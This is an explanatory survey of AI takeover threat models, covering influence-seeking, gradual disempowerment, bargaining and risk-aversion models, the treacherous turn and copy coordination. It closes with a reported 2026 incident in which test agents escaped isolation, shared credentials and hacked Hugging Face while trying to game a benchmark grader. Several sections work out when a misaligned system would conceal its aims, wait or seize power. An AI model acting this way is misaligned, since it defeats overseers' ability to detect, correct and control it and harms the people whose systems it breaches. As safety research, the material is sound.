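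Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals give a system reason to do so, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems a little at a time, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it could plan well enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

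Rewarding good behaviour might not stop misaligned AI systems from gaining influence. If people give more authority to systems that seem honest and helpful, the best way for a system to gain influence is to seem honest and helpful. Catching a system that is pretending requires overseers who understand more than it does. Once AI systems reason better than people, those overseers would have to be AI systems too, and training could make them seek influence for the same reasons.

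In Christiano's account, these systems behave well as long as people could recover if many of them failed at once. They provide good services and sensible advice, which brings them more work. Once people could no longer recover, the systems would have more to gain by taking control. He expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to cope with further failures. If people had promptly fixed every small failure until then, they might never have seen a medium-sized one that could have warned them. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it.

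Christiano based this account on reasoning about how training works and offered no measurements. It also assumes that many institutions already rely on AI, which he notes is less likely the faster AI improves, because a crisis could come before the systems had spread.

### Losing influence to a process that nobody intends

Humans could also lose influence even if no AI system sought it. Christiano points out that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, police using powerful AI might reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints, while actual crime stayed the same. Companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. People could correct such problems for a while, but he expects the corrections to eventually become too complicated for humans to work out.

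*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them on its side. If AI did their work, this pressure would weaken even if people could still vote. Companies and states would still have reason to keep replacing people with AI, because any that held back would fall behind competitors. Changes in one area would speed up changes in others. For instance, a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to protect jobs.

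As people come to depend on AI, AI systems can gain influence without any of them seeking power and without any single system ending up with much of it. If one hospital's system were seeking influence, finding it and replacing it with a well-behaved one would solve the problem. But if the problem were the hospital's dependence on AI, replacing the system wouldn't help, because the new one would take over the same tasks. This dependence would also help any system that did seek power, because people would already have handed over the positions it wanted.

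Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also react, as when people organise against new technologies or governments change course. A widely held belief can also alter events whether or not it is accurate. For example, a bank can fail because customers fear that it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to redirect or reverse the process, perhaps abruptly and before the most advanced systems exist.

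His historical examples show that opposition is likely, but not that it would be strong enough. Christiano had already allowed for popular movements and for states that slow down, but he expected the movements to be poorly directed and the states to fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is therefore about whether competition would defeat opposition. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people may not recognise a loss of cultural influence as a loss, because culture shapes what they want. Sahoo doesn't test this conjecture, and it applies less to jobs and votes, whose loss people would notice.

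### When AI would still need to treat humans well

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to examine how humans would fare as AI needed them less. In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Here s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and humans hold all the resources, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, humans get the same payoff from a fifth of the resources, so they are better off than before AI only if they hold more than that, and worse off if they hold less.

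The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of what it could, which Mohseni calls its independence. It produces θ of its maximum if it keeps everything and does without human help, and 1 − x if it gives humans a share x and keeps their help. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

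Humans need more than a fifth, so the AI's independence must be below 0.8. This assumes that sustaining human labour takes no more than a fifth of resources. If it took 30%, independence would have to be below 0.7.

Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails, for example by cutting off its electricity. The AI would give up a larger share to avoid the conflict. The table shows how much damage humans would need to be capable of to get more than a fifth.

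| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give humans for their help | Human payoff from that share, compared with before AI | Share of its potential output that humans must be able to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% | None |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% | More than 10% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 35% | More than 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | More than 20% |

The AI's capability does not affect the figures in the table, because greater capability raises its output with and without human help in the same proportion. But greater capability can make the percentages in the last column harder for humans to reach. Suppose humans could destroy half of the AI's potential output. If that output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, they could destroy only 5% of it, far less than they would need to if the AI were fully independent.

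These shares are the most that humans could get, and an AI with strong bargaining power would give them less. Suppose that sustaining human labour takes 10% of resources, and that humans would lose half of their old payoff in a conflict. An AI with all the bargaining power would then give them 10% of resources, leaving them with 62% of their old payoff, even if the AI couldn't function without them.

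Humans could still do well with a fully independent AI if it gave enough weight to their welfare. With s at 5, the weight must be at least 24% for an AI with a capability of 1, 76% for a capability of 10, and 97% for a capability of 100. Mohseni warns that the exact figures depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 100% as capability grows. This assumes that the AI can always use more resources. If its goal could be satisfied, a smaller weight would be enough.

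Mohseni's model assumes that greater capability makes AI more independent, gives it more bargaining power, increases what humans would lose in a conflict and reduces what the AI would lose. It doesn't show that AI will become independent. Mohseni accepts that AI may keep depending on humans if new tasks for them keep appearing. He also accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans might leave them as well off as before. But an AI could harm humans without fighting, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

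He supports the argument with cases in which a stronger partner stopped needing a weaker one. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had performed. Most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

### How misaligned variants could spread

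An AI that cares about humans may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Suppose AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give humans a fifth of their resources, while misaligned variants keep everything unless they are caught and penalized. In Mohseni's model, the misaligned variants spread if the average penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give away.

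If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, misaligned variants lose 15% of their resources on average and still gradually take over. If monitors catch 50%, the average loss is 25%, and the misaligned variants die out. The penalty can be a fine, but developers can also retire a variant, or customers can stop using it.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same AI population, because misaligned monitors might not report misaligned variants. Suppose that monitors would catch 80% of misaligned variants if they were all aligned, and that this rate is proportional to the aligned share of the population. With the same penalty of half their resources, misaligned variants die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half. Half is therefore another critical size, and Christiano's worry about automated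 overseers is a reason to think that a population could cross it.

The selection result depends heavily on the assumption that variants spread by keeping resources. At present, companies decide which models to copy and retire based on performance and profit. A variant that kept more resources for itself would probably be less useful to its owner. The assumption is more realistic if AI systems own resources and decide how to spend them.

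### How much people already defer to AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. The study used AI models to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. On a test set, the main model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

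The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort beliefs, for instance by confirming a user's delusion that people were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message written by the AI and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because many users would never return to the chatbot to report what happened.

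At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

Two of the findings bear on whether deference reinforces itself. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for these problems seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may reflect a change in who gave ratings. Users also approved of such conversations more often than average. Developers who train models to win users' approval could therefore encourage deference without intending to.

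A user who asks a chatbot what to text a partner gives it influence over one decision, which the chatbot usually cannot build on. Delegation at work is closer to the loop Christiano describes, because the system keeps its access and gets more tasks. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose sharply during 2026, which shows how fast delegation can happen. Anthropic is an unusual company, though, and that share measures how much work its staff have handed over, which may differ from how hard it would be to take back.

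### Conflict as a reason to delegate

War could push governments to delegate to AI faster. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which the strongest states don't fight each other directly. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946.

Countries at war have less time to test AI systems and more to lose by delaying their use. A long war also takes officials away from their usual work, so a government might use AI for the intelligence, coordination and decision-making those officials once handled. A misaligned system could gain access to sensitive information, the ability to issue commands and permission to act without human approval. Armed forces that had built their operations around it would find it hard to remove. If it misbehaved inside a conflict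 zone, outsiders might not know, and nobody might have both the legal authority and the physical access needed to shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study and give no probabilities for it. Armies might avoid unpredictable systems because mistakes in war are so damaging. Governments could require a person to approve important actions, and AI could strengthen weak institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption. It is also unclear whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition already creates.

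### Whether trade could keep the peace

Salib, who doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, also argues that legal rights could give them a reason to cooperate with humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are currently their owners' property. An owner would want to retrain or shut down a misaligned system, so the system would have reason to strike first, and humans would have reason to act before it did.

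They represent this as a game. If both sides attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans could then give an AI system compute in exchange for a new medicine, for example, and courts would enforce the deal. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but exchanges can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the maximum of 5,000 it could get by attacking.

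This result depends on both sides expecting the relationship to last. Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and say that doing so would generally just require more exchanges. But discounting can also prevent trade from ever being worth more than an attack. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, a side could expect about 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 in total, well below 5,000. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon, or expected to stop needing humans, would have much less reason to keep trading.

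Even if trade is worth more than conflict, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate. They oppose giving the systems rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, because these could quickly change the balance of power.

Property rights would also give AI systems a legal way to accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein reply that greater power leads to conflict only if an attack becomes worth more than continued trade. They suggest granting the rights on the condition that AI systems do not use their wealth to increase their ability to harm humans. But peace can still leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the AI had a 90% chance of winning the rest. The AI could expect 72% of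 the original resources from fighting and humans 8%, so both would be better off with a peace that left humans only 10%.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI, or if an AI becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. They think human labour could stay valuable even after AI surpassed humans at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can do a maintenance job in an hour, using compute that could otherwise do research worth $100. If a person takes two hours to do the same job, hiring them is worthwhile at any wage below $50 an hour.

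But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. If compute became so plentiful that the same amount did research worth only $2, the person could charge no more than $1 an hour. Mohseni also cites an exception that the economics writer Noah Smith allows for, which is that if energy can be turned into more computing, AI might gain more by using the energy that keeps people alive.

### Competition and the ability to take work back

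Competition among AI suppliers would help customers avoid depending on one system. If a hospital could switch to a rival's system for $3 million, its managers would need much less evidence of misalignment to remove the current one than if they had to spend $20 million rebuilding a human workforce. The hospital would still depend on AI, though, and the replacement might have similar flaws.

AI systems might also compete for human help, which would let humans bargain for more. In Mohseni's model, this could raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence, so humans would get no more than 10% if θ were 0.9. Copies of one model might bargain together instead of competing. Humans compete with each other too, and if several groups could supply the same thing, each would end up with no more than it would have without a deal. Only a group that controlled something the AI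 couldn't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would keep its leverage, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them. Mohseni compares this to the way states that raise little money from taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

Institutions could also preserve their ability to take back work they delegate to AI. The hospital might pay $1 million a year to keep a small team that regularly practised scheduling operations without AI. If this held the cost of removing the system to $4 million after five years, managers would remove it at an 8% chance of misalignment, instead of waiting until the chance exceeded 40%. But competing hospitals without such a team would have lower costs, so the precaution might not last unless regulators required it of every hospital.

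Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems need still comes from humans, as well as the systems' capabilities. He also thinks humans should secure binding commitments from AI systems while humans can still halt the move to more independent systems, because the AI would have more bargaining power in later negotiations.

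## Whether a misaligned system would keep accumulating, wait or stop

Each channel described so far depends on an AI system reinvesting its gains. In the earlier example of copies that pay for themselves, each copy's surplus funded half a new copy a month and people shut down 30% of copies a month, so the population grew by 20% a month. If the system spent 40% of that surplus on its ultimate goals, each copy would fund only 0.3 new ones a month, just enough to replace those shut down, and the population would stop growing.

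Reinvestment can happen without a motive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copying can become more common over generations even if none of them intends to reproduce. Suppose 1% of copies reinvest everything and grow in number by 20% a month, while the rest reinvest 60% and stay constant in number. After three years, the first group would make up 88% of the population. This selection happens only if copies differ in how much they reinvest, and people can counteract it by giving more resources to systems whose behaviour they like.

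### Goals that more power stops helping

A system that plans ahead has reason to reinvest only if more power would help it achieve its goal. Power becoming harder to gain is different from extra power becoming less useful. The imagined system that doubles its $1 million every month would have enough in less than four months if its goal cost $10 million, and would then have no reason to continue. A system that wants as many paper clips as possible would keep going even if each extra million took longer to earn than the one before.

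A system may keep accumulating power even if its goal can be satisfied. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paper clip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it has succeeded. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith replies that the takeover makes sense only if the AI has almost nothing to lose by trying. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has made the paper clip, and a failed takeover would ruin everything, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. A small competing motive could also be enough to stop it. A person who wanted one paper clip and a week with their family would not give up the week to become slightly surer about the paper clip.

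An AI that always wants more might still leave something for others. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and concludes that it would take some but not all of what they make. People who expected to lose everything would produce only enough to survive, leaving little to take. The AI would hold back only as long as it wanted what humans produce.

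How far ahead a system cares about results also matters. Carlsmith notes that an AI asked to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. Suppose that cooperating gives a system 20% of the available resources every month, while seizing power is certain to succeed but gives it nothing for the first year and everything afterwards. The system would cooperate if it valued each month's resources at less than about 87% of the previous month's. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly finds that short-sighted agents don't confront humans even when they face a considerable risk of shutdown.

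Companies want AI systems to handle projects that last months, which could lengthen the systems' time horizons. But a system that cares about next year's profits won't necessarily care about the distant future, and Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover.

### When seizing power beats cooperating

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how an AI values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Let p be its chance of seizing power successfully and U(x) the value it places on controlling a share x of resources. It should act if:

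p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Suppose a misaligned system would get 20% of all resources by cooperating, all of them by successfully seizing power, and none if it tried and failed. If it is risk-neutral, meaning it values twice the resources twice as much, it would try to seize power when its chance of success is above 20%. Systems with other attitudes to risk can have very different thresholds.

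| Value of a share x | Value of cooperating | Acts if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| x² (near-total control matters most) | 0.04 | 4% |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.2 | 20% |
| Square root of x | 0.45 | 45% |
| Full value from any share of at least 0.1 | 1 | Never |

Carlsmith adds that a system may dislike failure for its own sake, and may dislike things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. If failure were worth −0.2 to the risk-neutral system instead of 0, its threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.

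A system's p rises as it gains power, so a system that cooperates at first may later prefer to act. If p starts at 5% and doubles every six months as people give the system more work, it passes the risk-neutral threshold after a year and the square-root threshold after about 19 months. Offering the system more to cooperate as it became stronger would delay this.

A system that has passed the threshold may still do better by waiting. For example, a risk-neutral system might have a 40% chance of succeeding now and an 80% chance if it is still running in six months. If there is a 10% chance that its developers replace it before then, waiting gives it a 72% chance, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only a 32% chance, so it should act now.

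A system that expects to be replaced also has less reason to cooperate. If there is a 75% chance that its developers will retire it and it will lose its share, cooperation is worth 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the risk-neutral threshold falls from 20% to 5%. Promising to keep paying the system, or to preserve something it values after its retirement, would remove this incentive if the system believed the promise.

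### Why growing power undermines deals

An AI and humans could both gain from a deal that avoided conflict, but it might not last if the AI's power kept growing. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war, in which the two sides may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win or if neither can trust the other to keep the deal.

For example, suppose a conflict would destroy 10% of all resources, and humans have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 40% chance in a year. Fighting now would give humans an expected 72% of resources. In a year, the AI could expect 54% from fighting, so it would accept no less in a deal, leaving humans at most 46%. The AI might promise not to demand more, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Humans would therefore have reason to fight now, and an AI that foresaw this would have reason to hide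 how fast it was improving. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise predicts that a deal with a self-preserving AI would last only until the AI could take over.

Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capability to keep the balance of power stable. His argument applies to AI systems of roughly human-level power, not to ones that would lose almost nothing by fighting.

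### Training systems to avoid risk

If a system's value for resources levels off early, a small payment could outweigh even a good chance of taking over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to behave this way. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate. The proposal is to give AI systems values close to:

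U(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01 × w)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. The value of wealth rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. If such a system had a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of receiving a payment it had been promised, it would prefer a promised payment of about $394 to attempting a takeover. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

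This form of risk aversion would also obstruct gradual accumulation, because growing a business or investing money means taking risks. A system with these values would refuse to stake $1,000 on a 99.99% chance of doubling it. Getting richer wouldn't make it more willing, since its attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. Systems that were even more risk-averse would cause a different problem, because they might choose a near-certain $10 from theft over a larger but less certain payment for work.

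Offering payment would not stop a system that was more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought argues that developers could still make deals with earlier, less powerful systems and use their help to align later ones.

It is unclear whether training could make a system risk-averse when the stakes are enormous. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) finds that training can make language models risk-averse in situations unlike those they trained on, but it tested only models with 9 billion to 31 billion parameters. It does not establish whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation. Forethought reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes, but nobody can safely test whether it would hold when a system has a real opportunity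 to take over.

Leading models have mostly moved towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a guaranteed payment. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the study counts as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, so the trend isn't inevitable. The experiment can't distinguish dislike of risk from valuing each extra token less, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how agents behave in more realistic situations.

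### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against humans once it is strong enough to succeed. The AI would behave well to hide its aims, since people would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered them.

Such a system would avoid small grabs for power that people might notice. Suppose it expects a 40% chance of eventually taking over, and secretly copying some passwords would raise this to 41% if nobody caught it but reduce it to zero if somebody did. The theft is worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught is below about 2.4%. Permitted gains, such as new responsibilities, carry no such risk. The system might therefore accumulate power entirely through work that people gave it, or take unauthorized steps only where it expected nobody to look.

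In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan accepted that an unfriendly AI might give no sign of its aims until it was almost certain to win once it attacked openly. He was responding to a case for AI risk and rejected its claim that AI capability might grow very rapidly, but the argument for concealment requires only that the AI can foresee how people would react.

If a misaligned system might wait, it is less likely to grow visibly from one theft to the next, and good behaviour is less reassuring. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would have a 90% chance of misbehaving openly within a year, a year of good behaviour lowers their estimate to about 1%. If a patient misaligned system would have only a 5% chance of doing so, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%.

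Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a misaligned model waits and humans get no warning. The model, CoCo-Q, is in use only briefly and never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught, so nobody learns that it is misaligned. Its successor, CoCo-R, is also misaligned but can automate all AI research, and its deployment eventually leads to takeover. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this, because humans would have learned about the problem and received useful safety work.

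Concealment is difficult, however. The system has to recognise the danger of revealing itself before it does so, and then behave consistently in every conversation. It also has to judge when it is strong enough to act. Forethought points out that any apparent opportunity to take over might be a test. If the system thinks half of such opportunities are tests, it should estimate only a 20% chance of success for a plan that would otherwise have a 40% chance. Systems with poor judgement or little time before they are replaced may act too early and reveal their misalignment.

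### How misaligned a system would have to be

Whether the system cooperates or seizes power also depends on how much it cares about the harm it would cause. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe leaves this out. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to almost every AI without many of them pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. The stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents probably would pursue it that far.

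An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to take over the world. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough to give an AI such a reason. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI considers some forms of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, it values another goal so highly that achievable progress towards that goal outweighs the harm of disempowerment.

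In the earlier choice, let D be how bad the risk-neutral system considers human disempowerment, on a scale where everything it gains from success is worth 1. It acts if p × (1 − D) is above 0.2. If D is 0.3, it needs about a 29% chance of success, and if D is 0.8 or more, it won't act even if success is certain. A system that underweights disempowerment might have a D of 0.3 when people would want it to be 100. A system with a D of 100 could still act if its goal had no upper limit and it could reach a value of 1,000, which would be rapid swamping, but not if its goal had a maximum value of 1.

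Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that either kind is likely. A common argument is that developers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to find a cure for cancer. When Thorstad asked the older model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave moral reasons. He accepts that training produces some unintended goals, such as the key-collecting system's, but his examples of dramatic failure mostly involve very simple systems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises the same worry as the "wise fool" problem. Many arguments, he says, assume an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

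Thorstad also criticises a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that keeping options open is the best choice under most possible goals. For example, if shutdown leads to one state, carrying on leads to a choice of nine, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, carrying on is better 90% of the time. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the AI does things like counting sheep. With 91 such states, the same reasoning implies that 91% of goals favour entering Dreamland. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real AI would do. He thinks training matters much more than the number of possible goals, just as a person's upbringing makes them unlikely to value robbing old ladies.

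These objections are persuasive against the argument that catastrophe follows from the usefulness of power alone. Carlsmith partly agrees. He accepts that claims about "most" possible motivations lose their force once developers can select the motivations they want, but he considers it an open question whether developers can select well enough.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the original idea against Thorstad's earlier paper. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less when the two options can be ranked by how much power they give. Many options can't be ranked this way, because an "easy to please" agent mainly wants protection from a few terrible outcomes, while a "hard to please" one wants a better chance at a few excellent ones. But nearly all agents would value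 near-absolute power, so the theory predicts more about a system that could realistically get it, and may predict little in a world of many competing powers. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

Another reply is that a system can understand morality without acting on it. Thorstad acknowledges this, but GPT-4o's answer is little evidence of its motivation, because a system planning a treacherous turn would also say that it wouldn't harm anyone.

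Small errors in what a system values can also have large effects. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant whose manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but does best by sacrificing satisfaction completely. Suppose the restaurant has 10 units of effort, and the manager values each unit spent on meals at 3 and each unit spent on satisfaction at 2. Putting everything into meals gives the highest total, 30. If the value of each instead rose with the square root of the effort, the best choice would put about 31% into satisfaction. Diminishing returns can therefore protect things that a system undervalues. The paper shows that catastrophic outcomes are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

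### Whether copies would act as one agent

Copies of an AI system have the same parameters, but they might not work for each other's benefit. A copy's goal might be for there to be more paper clips, whichever system makes them, or it might be to succeed at its own task.

Suppose 1,000 copies could try to take over together. Each copy that joins raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and gives up a payment worth 0.0002 of all resources. A copy that values resources equally no matter which copy controls them expects to gain 0.001 of all resources by joining, so it joins. A copy that cares only about its own thousandth of the winnings expects to gain 0.000001, so it keeps its payment. It might also report the others for a reward. Each selfish copy would rather leave the risk to others, like the states that failed to unite against a conqueror. Forethought recommends paying every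 copy, since paying just one would be enough only if they all cared about each other's gains.

Systems with different goals would also have to divide what they won. If five needed to cooperate and split everything equally, each would get 0.2 even if success were certain, no more than it would get by cooperating with humans in the earlier example.

Goldstein argues that AI systems could act collectively even without shared goals. They might begin with strikes against companies that use AI workers, then pool money, make joint decisions and protect each other from attack. Large AI-run corporations could have a similar effect. Systems that coordinated poorly might still disrupt governments through something like guerrilla warfare. These institutions would take time to build, so people would have more chances to notice them than to notice an agreement among copies that already had the same goals.

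Many copies of an AI system run only for the length of one task. A copy that exists for ten minutes can't benefit from a takeover that needs a year, so it would contribute only if it cared about what happened after it stopped. It would also have to care about that to save resources for later copies or leave them instructions.

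## Step-by-step escalation observed in AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left messages, login details and tools for one another, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the incidents AI companies have disclosed, this one shows most clearly how one gain in access can lead to another. OpenAI published its own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a more independent one. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

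### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

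Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. On July 8 an agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and it found a way to leave messages there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents gained | What they used it for |
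|---|---|---|
| July 8 | A shared message board | Pooling discoveries about the test |
| July 9 | Control of an outside machine with open internet access | Searching the web, and later launching attacks |
| July 10 | Hugging Face users' login details, which were exposed online | Trying to open private datasets |
| July 11, early morning | Files from a Hugging Face server, including some of the company's own login details | Downloading private data and looking for deeper access |
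| July 11, afternoon | The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers | Spreading to connected systems |
| July 12 | Administrator-level access to several systems | Copying more private data |

Most of these gains depended on earlier ones. For example, the agents needed internet access to search for exposed login details, and they had to get into one of Hugging Face's servers before they could spread through its internal systems.

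The main steps also came faster for a while. The login details were discovered about 35 hours after the message board opened. An agent extracted the first server files 19 hours later, and another was running commands 11 hours after that. Administrator-level access followed in a little under 13 hours. This could be a self-reinforcing loop that sped up and then levelled off, but OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, which may explain the faster progress. The earlier agents had not used anything they gained to pay for or create the new ones.

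### How the agents cooperated

One agent, which had an unusually large budget for its task, took over the notes of the agent that started the message board and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also developed signals for claiming jobs and stopping each other's actions, but sometimes still came into conflict. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

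Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. However, recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had nothing to lose, because the grader would disqualify it anyway. This is good evidence that copies of a model will cooperate when they have little to lose, and weak evidence that they would make large sacrifices for each other.

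OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes they carried the habit over to unofficial channels. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

### Why they attacked

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about how it worked.

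Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored, ahead of stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI said in its first statement, on July 21, that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and took login details and servers because these seemed useful for passing it. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which occurred here in a far more realistic setting than a game of hide-and-seek.

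Passing a test is a goal that an agent can fully achieve, yet it led to a large attack because the agents couldn't be sure they had achieved it. Bostrom describes a similar problem in an AI that seizes power to check on one paper clip. Carlsmith replied that only a system with almost nothing to lose would do this. Many of these agents were in that position because they expected to fail if they did nothing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest, relative to their number.

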